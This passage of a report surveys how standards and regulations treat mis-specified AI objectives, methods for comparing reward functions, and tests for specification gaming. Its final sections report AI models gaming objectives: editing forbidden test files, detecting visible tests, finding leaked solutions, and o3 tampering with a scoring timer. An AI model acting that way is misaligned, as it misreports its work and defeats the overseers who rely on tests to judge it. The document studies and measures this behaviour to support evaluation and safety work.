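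The word "validation" adds to the difficulty. Machine learning engineers usually use it to mean checking during development that training has converged on a stable model, while safety engineers use it to mean showing that the system serves its purpose. The report warns that convergence doesn't guarantee the quality of the final product, and gives reward hacking as an example. The camera's model does converge, so if a contract required only a "validated" model, both parties could accept it and not discover the problem until the first break-in.

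The report recommends testing with several metrics, because any single metric discards information and may hide a safety problem. It also recommends monitoring after release. Testers of a reinforcement learning system may have no reliable list of correct answers to compare with its behaviour, but they can run a well-tested alternative system beside it and look for differences. A conventional program that drove the racing car slowly round the track, for example, would immediately reveal the circling. The alternative must be independent, because a second car trained on "don't crash" would behave like the first.

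If none of this gives enough confidence, engineers can redesign the equipment so that safety doesn't depend on the AI component, or add a simpler supervising function that keeps the component within safe limits. Safety engineers often prefer these approaches to perfecting the component. For example, a supervisor that forced the camera to move on every ten seconds would remove most of the danger, even though the reward would be just as flawed.

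TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers but can't set requirements. SC 42 is replacing it with a technical specification in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 provides requirements on risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, among other things. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which covers examples of application, was at the committee draft stage when comments closed on 11 April 2026. If Part 1 carries over the passage on reward hacking as a requirement, it would be the most direct obligation on this subject in any ISO or IEC text on AI. It would still apply only to AI that performs a safety function, helps to design one, or is guarded by one.

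### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

European law comes closer to addressing a system's objectives and its purpose together. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines an AI system partly by the "explicit or implicit objectives" for which it infers its outputs. Most duties on high-risk systems depend instead on the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. In a recital, the legislators state that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context, but they attach no duty to this statement.

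Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose, and to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse. They must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit its intended purpose. Few other texts impose a legal duty to choose a suitable metric. The duty covers the metric used in testing, but a provider can train the system on a different one.

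The Act's most relevant provision is in Annex IV, on technical documentation, which requires a provider of a high-risk system to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", its main design choices and assumptions, and its intended purpose. Recruitment tools are on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the file for a tool like Amazon's would have to say something like the purpose is to identify strong applicants and the system optimises for similarity to past hires. An official who read both statements could ask whether similarity to past hires is a good measure of an applicant's strength.

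The EU AI Act doesn't tell the provider to ask first whether the objective matches the intended purpose. A provider can also make the two match on paper by describing the purpose as "to rank applicants as our recruiters would", and the tool would still mark down women. A check on intent alone would miss this, but the Act's duty to manage risks to fundamental rights should cover it, because discrimination in hiring is a foreseeable harm whatever the stated purpose. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess how the design of their recommender systems contributes to risks such as illegal content and harm to public debate.

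The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The adopted text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Providers will look to standards for the detail. European bodies have adopted both of SC 42's main texts, ISO/IEC 23894 in 2024 and ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026, but adoption as a European standard doesn't by itself bring the legal presumption of compliance. ISO/IEC 23894 is also a poor fit for Article 9, because it helps an organisation manage uncertainty about its own objectives, while the Act is about harm to other people. JTC 21, the European committee on AI, has therefore been drafting a separate risk-management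 standard, prEN 18228. Mis-specified objectives would fit well in a list of risk sources in that standard.

### Loss of control in the European code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter is for the most capable of these models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

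Developers who sign that chapter agree to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists misalignment with human intent or values as one possible cause.

It also lists risk sources, divided into what a model can do (capabilities), what it tends to do (propensities), and its access, tools and setting. Misalignment with human intent is among the propensities, along with discriminatory bias, a tendency to deceive, and resistance to having its goals changed. Separating capabilities from propensities improves on most lists, because a model may be able to delete a database but never be inclined to, and evaluators have to test the two differently.

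A propensity is a feature of the trained model. The Code therefore addresses the problem at the level of the model's behaviour, where the effects of bad rewards, goal misgeneralisation and chance in training look alike. A developer who finds that its model deceives evaluators addresses the Code's concern by measuring that tendency and keeping the risk acceptable. The Code leaves the developer's engineers to determine whether the reward caused it.

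Other duties partly make up for this. Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on how they intend a model to behave, including the principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. The Act separately requires a general-purpose model's technical documentation to cover what the model is designed to optimise for, where applicable. The AI Office can obtain a statement of designer intent, a description of the objective and measurements of behaviour, and no other regulator in this comparison can clearly call for all three. However, the EU hasn't required anyone to compare them and explain the differences.

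The Code covers only severe harms from a small number of very large models. A chatbot that flatters its users because raters rewarded flattery may well be misaligned with its developer's intent, but the developer could reasonably conclude that the problem is not a systemic risk.

### China's framework

China's main policy text on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, also approaches the subject through loss of control. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, released version 2.0 in September 2025, a year after the first. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from applying it, and the wider social effects of its use. It gives much more attention than the first version to AI escaping human control, and adds preventing this to its governing principles.

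The framework isn't binding law, but TC260 also writes China's technical standards in this area, so the framework's categories are likely to shape texts that do bind companies. For loss of control, the framework mainly recommends that people keep the final decision and be able to stop a system. Those measures would limit the damage from an agent with a badly specified objective if somebody was watching it, but would do nothing about a recommender with the same flaw, because it appears to be working and nobody wants to stop it.

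Despite their quite different political systems, China and the EU both officially recognized the extreme version of the problem, loss of control, before the ordinary one. NIST's concept paper did the same in 2021. Loss of control is easier to present as a category because everyone can agree that it would be bad, whereas identifying a mis-specified hiring tool requires someone to define good hiring.

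### Two government roadmaps

Researchers who couldn't get mis-specification into NIST's framework hoped NIST would add it to the roadmap. Two other roadmaps suggest that such documents tend to cover plans for methods and institutions, while the risks are chosen elsewhere.

The United States and the EU published their *Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management* on 1 December 2022. It covered shared terminology, cooperation on international standards and tools, and the monitoring of existing and emerging risks. The terminology work produced a first list of 65 terms in May 2023. To monitor risks, the two sides planned a tracker based on use cases and evidence of incidents and harms. Like the AI RMF's list of harms, a tracker organised by harm would not have shown when a bad objective was the cause. The planned joint tests of AI risks could have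 included tests of objectives, but the roadmap didn't commit anyone to them.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, covers the people who provide assurance, which means measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. The government found problems with the quality of assurance services, a shortage of skills, and assurers' lack of access to information about the systems they assess. It planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to work on a code of ethics, a skills framework and the information that assurers need.

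The point about access matters most for mis-specification. An outside auditor can test a product for bias or inaccuracy by feeding it inputs and studying the outputs, but has to see the objective to compare it with its purpose. Companies tend to treat reward functions and training methods as trade secrets. If the consortium's list of necessary information included the training objective and the reasons for choosing it, the UK would have removed a practical obstacle to this comparison, even without naming the risk.

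### A catalogue for standards drafters

Standards committees already have text they could copy for the entry missing from the ISO lists. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues what can go wrong with general-purpose AI during development, training and deployment. It describes each risk source, with examples where useful, and lists both established and experimental measures for managing the risks. The catalogue is written for people who draft standards, is neutral between legal systems, and is in the public domain, so a committee can paste an entry into a draft without asking permission.

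The catalogue lists specification gaming as a risk source and tampering with a reward or measurement as a related one. Specification gaming fits much better than the Code's "misalignment with human intent" because it describes how the failure happens, and an assessor can look for it in a particular reward function. Its inclusion also partly answers the objection that drafters had nothing to cite in 2022.

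The catalogue is only a partial answer, because it is so broad that it gives little guidance on what to do first. A committee still has to decide which entries deserve a requirement and what evidence would show that a company had met it. The catalogue gives drafters wording for a risk source but no accepted test, and Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures it lists are experimental.

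### The texts compared

The table below shows where each text comes closest to describing a mis-specified objective. Several of the terms in the third column cover only part of the problem, or cover much else as well.

| Text | Where it puts the risk | What it calls it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, *Out of control* | Causes of control-system failure | Inadequate specification | Nothing; guidance from case studies |
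| ISO 21448 | Causes of hazardous behaviour in road vehicles | Insufficiency of specification | Find and evaluate insufficiencies, change the design, test known and unknown scenarios |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk sources, under the life cycle | Flawed design process | Nothing; guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Controls on requirements and validation | No name | A management system, with controls for documenting goals and evaluating systems |
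| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Problems of learning from the environment | Reward hacking | Nothing; describes countermeasures |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation and testing of high-risk systems | No name | State the purpose and what the system optimises for; test with metrics that suit the purpose |
| EU Code of Practice | Model propensities; loss of control | Misalignment with human intent | Signatories assess and manage the risk, and report how they intend the model to behave |
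| China's framework 2.0 | Risks of AI escaping human control | Loss of control | Nothing binding; recommends human control |
| EU–US Joint Roadmap | A planned tracker of risks | No name | Nothing of companies |
| UK assurance roadmap | Assurers' access to information | No name | Nothing of companies |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Risk sources for general-purpose AI | Specification gaming | Nothing; text for drafters to reuse |

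## Checking the objective itself before a system is trained on it

A committee that copied an entry on specification gaming into its standard would still need a test for it. The easiest time to run one is before training, when the objective is only a document or a few lines of code. In 2021 Rudner and Toner knew of no widely applicable protocol or theoretical tool that could ensure a system's behaviour would match its ideal specification. No method guarantees this today either, but developers can examine an objective in several ways, some of which require only discussion.

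### Asking what the objective would reward

Rudner and Toner's question about what perverse behaviour an objective could encourage requires no mathematics. Suppose a video platform plans to train a recommender to maximise minutes watched. A review team writes down every way it can think of to raise that number, whether or not anyone would want it, and then marks the ones the designers would reject. The list might look like this:

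- find videos that people enjoy
- choose a 20-minute video over a 2-minute one that answers the same question
- favour series that end each episode on a cliffhanger
- start another video automatically at two in the morning
- lead some viewers towards extremist material

The platform would put only the first in its advertising. Each of the others suggests a change to the objective, a limit on the system, or at least something to measure later, such as minutes watched after midnight.

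The weakness is that the team can only list what it can imagine. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) offers more structure, with eight sanity checks for reward functions. It applies them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and finds several common patterns of bad design. One check is whether the reward unintentionally encourages undesired behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that nobody can verify this by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and suggests that software for generating critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automating the check. This is a fair objection to treating the check as proof that a reward is safe, but a reviewer who finds even one undesired behaviour has learned something useful.

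### Hazard analysis of a recommender

Safety engineers have a more systematic method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst treats a system as a controller that acts on something and receives feedback from it. *An STPA Primer* (2013) lists the basic steps: establish the engineering foundations, identify unsafe control actions, and identify their causes. The foundations include the accidents to prevent and a diagram of who or what controls what.

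For the video platform, one possible accident is that a viewer comes to support violence after months of extremist videos. The control action is choosing the next video, and the analyst asks when this would be unsafe, including whether the system could do it at the wrong time or for too long. A reviewer who judged videos one at a time would miss the danger of a sequence, since one extremist clip in a news report may do no harm, but a tenth in a row, shown to a lonely teenager, might.

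When looking for causes, the analyst can use a checklist from *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Liu and Dean, 2022), which applies ideas from the same school of safety engineering without carrying out a full STPA. A controller needs a goal, actions that have an effect, a model of the thing it controls, and feedback. Recommenders are weak on all four. Their goal usually includes clicks but no safety constraint, partly because people haven't agreed on what counts as an accident. The effect of a recommendation is harder to trace than that of turning a steering wheel. Their model predicts what people will click, not how people's moods or beliefs will change, and their feedback is mostly watch time.

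A mis-specified objective belongs under "goal", but the other three can produce the same harm. In 2018 Facebook began prioritising posts that attracted long comments, using a metric it called Meaningful Social Interactions. The *Wall Street Journal* later uncovered internal reports that the change had made the platform more toxic and divisive. Liu and Dean attribute this to a poor model of how people would react. Long comments may have become a sign of hostility only after users and publishers responded to the metric. The feedback was at fault on YouTube Kids, since small children may not realise that a video is disturbing and are unlikely to report it.

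The Facebook case shows a weakness in checking objectives in advance, because the metric might have passed when it was checked. STPA at least prompts the analyst to consider how people will respond. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which examines how readily the method transfers to AI, notes that it explicitly includes the effect of people, processes and surroundings on safety. STPA also takes far longer than Rudner and Toner's question, so it suits a platform with a billion users better than a toy racing car.

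### Testing a reward with edited examples

Once a reward function is written as code, developers can test it like any other program. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward for AI agents that search a collection of texts, answer a question and cite their sources. The reward combined the quality of the answer, how well the sources supported it, the cost of searching, and penalties for several kinds of cheating. To test it without training a system, the researchers took logs of past runs, made one dishonest change to each, and scored both versions. The reward failed if the dishonest version scored at least as high as the original.

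The reward correctly gave lower scores to runs with the searches deleted and runs with invented citations, on all 593 questions in the main comparison. It was less reliable when a citation was swapped for a real passage that the agent had never retrieved. When the most successful of up to eight such swaps was chosen, the dishonest run scored at least as high as the honest one in 6.66% of cases. A heavier penalty for this one offence reduced the figure to zero, but under a much stricter reward with several more penalties it was 3.37%. One of the added penalties applied to citations missing from the benchmark's own list of supporting passages, and a swap could remove that penalty from a run that had already incurred it. Adding rules to a reward can therefore bring back a flaw that a simpler rule had removed.

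The researchers then trained agents on the repaired reward. Citation precision improved by about two percentage points, but the agents committed the targeted offence no less often. The offence had come up in only 18 of 58,368 training runs, so the agents had very few examples to learn from. An audit like this is good evidence of how a reward scores the cases it covers, but much weaker evidence of what a system will learn.

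### The EPIC distance

Edited examples expose individual faults in a reward function, but comparing two reward functions overall requires a distance measure. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work. It makes a reward function and its double look different, although a system trained on either would behave the same way. It also makes two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs look almost identical, although they encourage opposite behaviour.

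Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to solve this. It starts by removing differences that cannot change the best behaviour. Engineers often add hints to a reward to speed up learning, such as a bonus for moving closer to a goal and a matching penalty for moving away. If Φ(s) scores how promising a situation s is, the hint for moving from s to s′ is

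γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long run the hints cancel, except for an amount that depends only on where the system started. They therefore favour no policy over any other (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). The boat that circled the harbour was earning a different kind of bonus, since it collected points again on every circuit.

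To remove the hints, EPIC replaces the reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in situation s and arriving in s′, with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is the average over randomly drawn situations S and S′ and actions A. A hint attached to s or s′ appears once in the original reward and once in the average with the opposite sign, so the two cancel.

The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, and convert it into a distance:

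D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0 gives about 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. A correlation of 0.8 gives √0.1, or about 0.32. Doubling a reward doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

EPIC can reveal a fault that a test of the trained system would miss. Suppose a user likes outcome A best, then B, then C, but the reward function ranks them A, C, B. The trained system goes to A and appears to work perfectly. If A becomes unavailable after release, the system goes to C, the user's last choice. EPIC covers all three outcomes, so it detects the difference before training.

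Gleave and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the regret, which is how much intended reward a developer loses by using the best policy for the proxy instead of the best policy for the intended reward:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the intended reward, and K is larger when the chosen moves are a poor match for those the two policies would make. The guarantee is very loose. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and ‖R‖ = 1, a distance of 0.32 limits the loss to about 506, but a system that collected a reward of 1 at every step would total only 100. The formula shows that the loss approaches zero as the distance does, but a developer can't use it to decide whether a distance of 0.32 is good enough.

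EPIC's choice of moves is also a problem. It draws situations independently, so it may evaluate the reward for impossible moves, such as the racing car jumping from the start line to the far side of the track. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function can be inaccurate on moves unlike those in its training data.

### What STARC repairs

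EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy identically. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances, the Standardised Reward Comparison metrics, that equal zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Giving two points for one outcome and nothing for the other is the same, on average, as giving one point for either, so the difference can't affect which policy is better. STARC removes such differences along with the hints, then rescales both reward functions and measures the distance between them.

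STARC also has a more useful guarantee than EPIC. EPIC's limit on regret depends on the size of the reward numbers, which can be large even when every policy earns about the same total. STARC compares the loss with the gap between the best and worst policies, so it indicates how much of the available benefit is at stake. The guarantee covers any two policies, including half-trained ones. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance guarantees a large loss for some pair of policies.

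Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in very small random environments, with 32 states and four actions. A STARC distance correlated clearly better with the actual loss than EPIC did, at 0.856 against 0.778.

STARC depends on how the environment responds to actions, so a result for one racetrack may not hold on another. It is also difficult to estimate in larger settings. In a simulation of a robot arm, the researchers compared a reward with a version of itself that differed only by added hints. The true distance was 0, but their estimate was about 0.9. Their estimate for the reward's exact opposite was about 1.7, and the rewards in between fell in the expected order. Estimates like these can rank candidate rewards, but a standard that accepted only distances below 0.5 would have wrongly rejected the version with added hints.

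### A theorem about safe proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a proxy omitting some details of the intended reward will almost always rank some pair of policies in the opposite order from the intended reward. They call two such reward functions hackable, because switching policy can raise the proxy while lowering the intended reward.

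The theorem applies to environments with finitely many situations and actions, where the reward depends only on the current step. The set of available policies must also contain an "open set", which roughly means that a system can adjust its probabilities of taking each action by small amounts in any direction. Under these conditions, two rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same score. Outside that exception, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any policies differently from the true reward.

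The argument is simplest when a system can choose at random between two policies, with any odds, and then follow the one chosen. If the intended reward and the proxy never conflict, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose a third policy is worth as much as a 60% chance of the best policy, and otherwise the worst, under the intended reward, but only as much as a 40% chance under the proxy. A 50% chance of the best policy then has a lower intended reward than the third policy but a higher proxy score, so the pair of rewards is hackable. This is avoided only if the two percentages are equal for every policy, which makes the rankings identical.

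A cleaning robot from the same paper shows why the set of policies matters. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot can only clean a room or not clean it, the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking. If the robot can also act at random, the ranking can reverse. Cleaning only the attic earns one point on both measures, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten earns 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies that differ in what they do, an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. When policies can be random, considering only those close to the best doesn't help, because that set still contains an open set.

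A developer can honestly certify that raising its proxy will never make things worse only if it has reproduced the intended ranking exactly or restricted what the system can do. A proxy without this guarantee may still work in practice, because training may never reach the pairs of policies that make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the intended reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it produces a worse result than the reference policy. This definition is more relevant to a company replacing an existing system, which mainly wants to know whether the new system will be worse than the old one.

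### Five policies

Suppose the video platform can choose among five ways of recommending videos and knows how much viewers value each one on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Minutes watched (proxy) | Value to viewers (intended) |
|---|---|---|
| Random videos | 10 | 2 |
| The most popular videos | 20 | 4 |
| Videos similar to ones the viewer liked | 30 | 6 |
| The same, plus some new subjects | 40 | 8 |
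| Ever more extreme versions of the last video | 50 | 1 |

On the first four policies the correlation is perfect, so the distance is 0. Including the fifth cuts the correlation to 0.11 and raises the distance to 0.67. (EPIC applies the same formula to rewards for single steps rather than totals for whole policies.) A team that examined only the first four would report that the proxy was flawless, even though training on it would steer the system toward the fifth.

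Including the bad policy in the sample isn't enough if it is rare. If it makes up 1% of the sample and the other four policies share the rest equally, the correlation is 0.92 and the distance only 0.20, even though the policy with the most minutes is still the worst for viewers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example with three possible answers to a prompt. The worst answer appears only 2% of the time but has the highest reward, at 0.64 compared with 0.62 for the best answer. Across the model's ordinary output, the correlation between reward and quality is still about 0.88.

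The damage depends on how many policies the platform tries. Suppose engineers draw policies at random from the pool in which the extreme one makes up 1%, and keep whichever has the most minutes. With one draw, the average value to viewers is about 5.0. With ten draws it rises to 7.2, because the engineers usually find the fourth policy and seldom the fifth. It falls to 3.6 with 100 draws and 1.3 with 300.

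### How far to push an imperfect proxy

Researchers call this rise and fall overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully in language models. They used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of expensive human ratings, trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model against the proxies.

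They measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. The gain in gold score, R, followed a different formula for each method:

- best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

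α represents the early benefit and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up with it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n gives its greatest gain at d = 2, which takes about 148 answers, and the whole gain has gone by d = 4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully at up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training comparisons gave better results, while larger language models overoptimised about as much as smaller ones. They found no simple formula relating the results to the amount of comparison data. They warned against using KL divergence to compare methods, since reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same effect.

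The formulas have fit similar experiments reasonably well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. Later work has mainly changed researchers' views of the curve's shape and where it peaks.

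*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward can rise and then fall as optimisation against a proxy continues, but can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. A proxy that is always five points too high does no harm, because it ranks outputs correctly. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kind of behaviour that optimisation finds.

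Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. Collecting more data helps very slowly, because doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

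Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy model, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M for 99.0%, and a straight line in M for only 57.1%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. They used a gold model in place of people, and have not yet tested the formula with real human preferences or by training a language model against the proxy.

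Other recent work is about slowing the decline. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the effect of a proxy's errors grows exponentially as developers relax the penalty for drifting from the original model, and explains theoretically why combining several reward models helps. Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round brings a smaller improvement.

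*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that score only outcomes, in complex environments. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues such an objective tends to cause a catastrophe. To prevent this through the objective alone, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The model assumes that the system knows its environment and maximises the objective perfectly, which is a strong assumption even for a very capable system.

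### The missing reference

EPIC, STARC and the overoptimisation experiments all compare a proxy with an intended reward, but a developer who had the intended reward in usable form would train on it. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest building several reward models with different methods or data and placing more trust in the largest group that agrees. This could expose a fault in one method, but it would miss an error that all the models share, such as a preference for confident answers learned from the raters.

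People can often rank behaviour that they couldn't describe in a formula. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses this in its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone looks at pairs of runs and chooses the better one in each, and the developer checks which run the reward function scores higher. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

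P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only in the person's judgement. The five recommendation policies form ten pairs, with P = 6, Q = 4 and no ties, so the coefficient is 0.2. All four pairs ranked in opposite orders include the extreme policy, so the coefficient would be 1 without it.

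This is probably the most practical of the numerical checks, but it works only if somebody includes the extreme policy among the examples. A team that had already asked how a system could raise minutes watched would include it. The mathematical methods therefore depend on the informal review, and a developer who skipped that review could get an excellent coefficient for a bad objective.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that in practice nobody can fully translate a developer's intent into a formal objective. They add that training introduces its own errors, so a system would depart from even a perfect objective.

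## Testing whether a trained system games its objective

If training can make a system depart from even a perfect objective, developers also need to check what the trained system does. This is easier in one respect than checking a reward function in advance, because developers don't have to write a formula for what they want, and only need tasks on which people can tell whether the system did it.

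### Scoring each run twice

Researchers usually score the same run in two ways. The system knows or can work out the stated score, but a stricter check of the real goal is hidden from it. If a run passes the first and fails the second, the system may be gaming its objective.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program that sorts invoices by date. The agent can see ten unit tests (short programs that check whether code gives the right answers), and the company keeps ten more hidden. In 100 attempts, the agent passes the visible tests 60 times, and in 45 of those it also passes the hidden ones. A reviewer reads the code from the other 15 and finds that six contain ordinary mistakes, while nine detect the visible tests and return the expected answers. The agent gamed the task in 9% of its attempts, or 15% of its apparent successes. The 9% figure would be higher if the company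 also counted failed attempts at gaming. Studies differ on what they count, so their rates are often not comparable.

A company still has to read the code its system writes, because code can pass its tests and still be poor for ordinary reasons rather than gaming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes running an agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

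Comparing two conditions can reveal gaming that no single run would show. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) had models act as a customer service agent for friendly and belligerent simulated customers. The agent must end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. Any one missing link could be an oversight, but if a model left out the link for 30% of the belligerent customers and 5% of the friendly ones, its gaming rate would be the difference, 25%.

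### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed most of the need to read a system's output for signs of gaming by making the tasks impossible to pass honestly. They took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and had a language model alter the unit tests to conflict with the written task description. For example, if a correct program returns 2 for some input, the altered test might require 3. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that contradicts it.

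In the main experiments, models had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test looked wrong. A model that passes the tests has therefore broken its instructions, so the ideal score is 0%.

One set had 103 short programming problems and the other had 349 repairs to real software projects, each in a one-off and a conflicting version. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only three of the 103 one-off short problems (2.9%). Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting repairs and o3 passed 49%. More capable models generally gamed more often, although the newer Claude models gamed less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

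Claude models and Qwen3-Coder gamed the tests mostly by editing them, which the instructions forbade, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods, including code written to recognise a particular test. Making the test files read-only will stop the editing but not the other methods. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

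Zhong and colleagues also found that models gamed the impossible version of a task more often when the original was easy. This counts against the idea that models take shortcuts mainly because the work is too hard. Repeated failure seems to matter a little, since letting models submit several times, with feedback, raised the average gaming rate on the conflicting repairs from 33% to 38%.

### The government's own graders

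The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has found similar behaviour in tests designed for other purposes. It searched records of its earlier tests with an AI-based review tool, and people then checked every successful case the tool reported. Hamin and Edelman published the results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a late 2025 post on the centre's blog.

The centre divides the cases into two kinds. In "solution contamination", a model gets hold of an answer it was not supposed to have. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. NIST reports these successful cases:

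- **Repairing software (498 tasks, one run per model):** o4-mini passed the tests on five tasks without a real repair, and o3 looked up a later version of the code on two. The reviewers found no such cases for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.
- **Finding a hidden string in a hacking exercise (40 tasks):** GPT-5 found a published solution online three times and o3 did so once.
- **Attacking a server through a specified flaw (15 tasks):** five models caused the required effect in some other way, in one case by simply overloading the server.

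Attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the hidden string on at least one task, and none ever guessed correctly.

Zhong and colleagues drew the 349 repairs in ImpossibleBench from the same benchmark that NIST used, yet GPT-5 gamed 76% of the one-off repairs in ImpossibleBench and none in NIST's test. The agent software and detection methods differed, and NIST's tool may have missed cases, but the results probably differed mainly because GPT-5 could solve many of the original tasks honestly. ImpossibleBench shows what a model does when it can't complete a task honestly, while NIST's counts show how often gaming affects an ordinary test. A business needs to know both, because its staff will sometimes ask for things that can't be done.

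NIST attributes grader gaming to a gap between what the evaluator wants (a repaired program) and what the grading function checks (a program that passes the tests). It concludes that scoring functions must both capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. This describes a mis-specified objective more clearly than anything in the AI RMF, although NIST was writing about its own graders and for evaluators.

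### What METR found in 2025

METR had already catalogued reward hacking in its own evaluations by monitoring models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working. It drew the strong conclusion that the systems know users would not want this behaviour and "cheat anyway". In one case, which Zhong and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 was working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and tampered with the timer so that the scoring program would record a better result.

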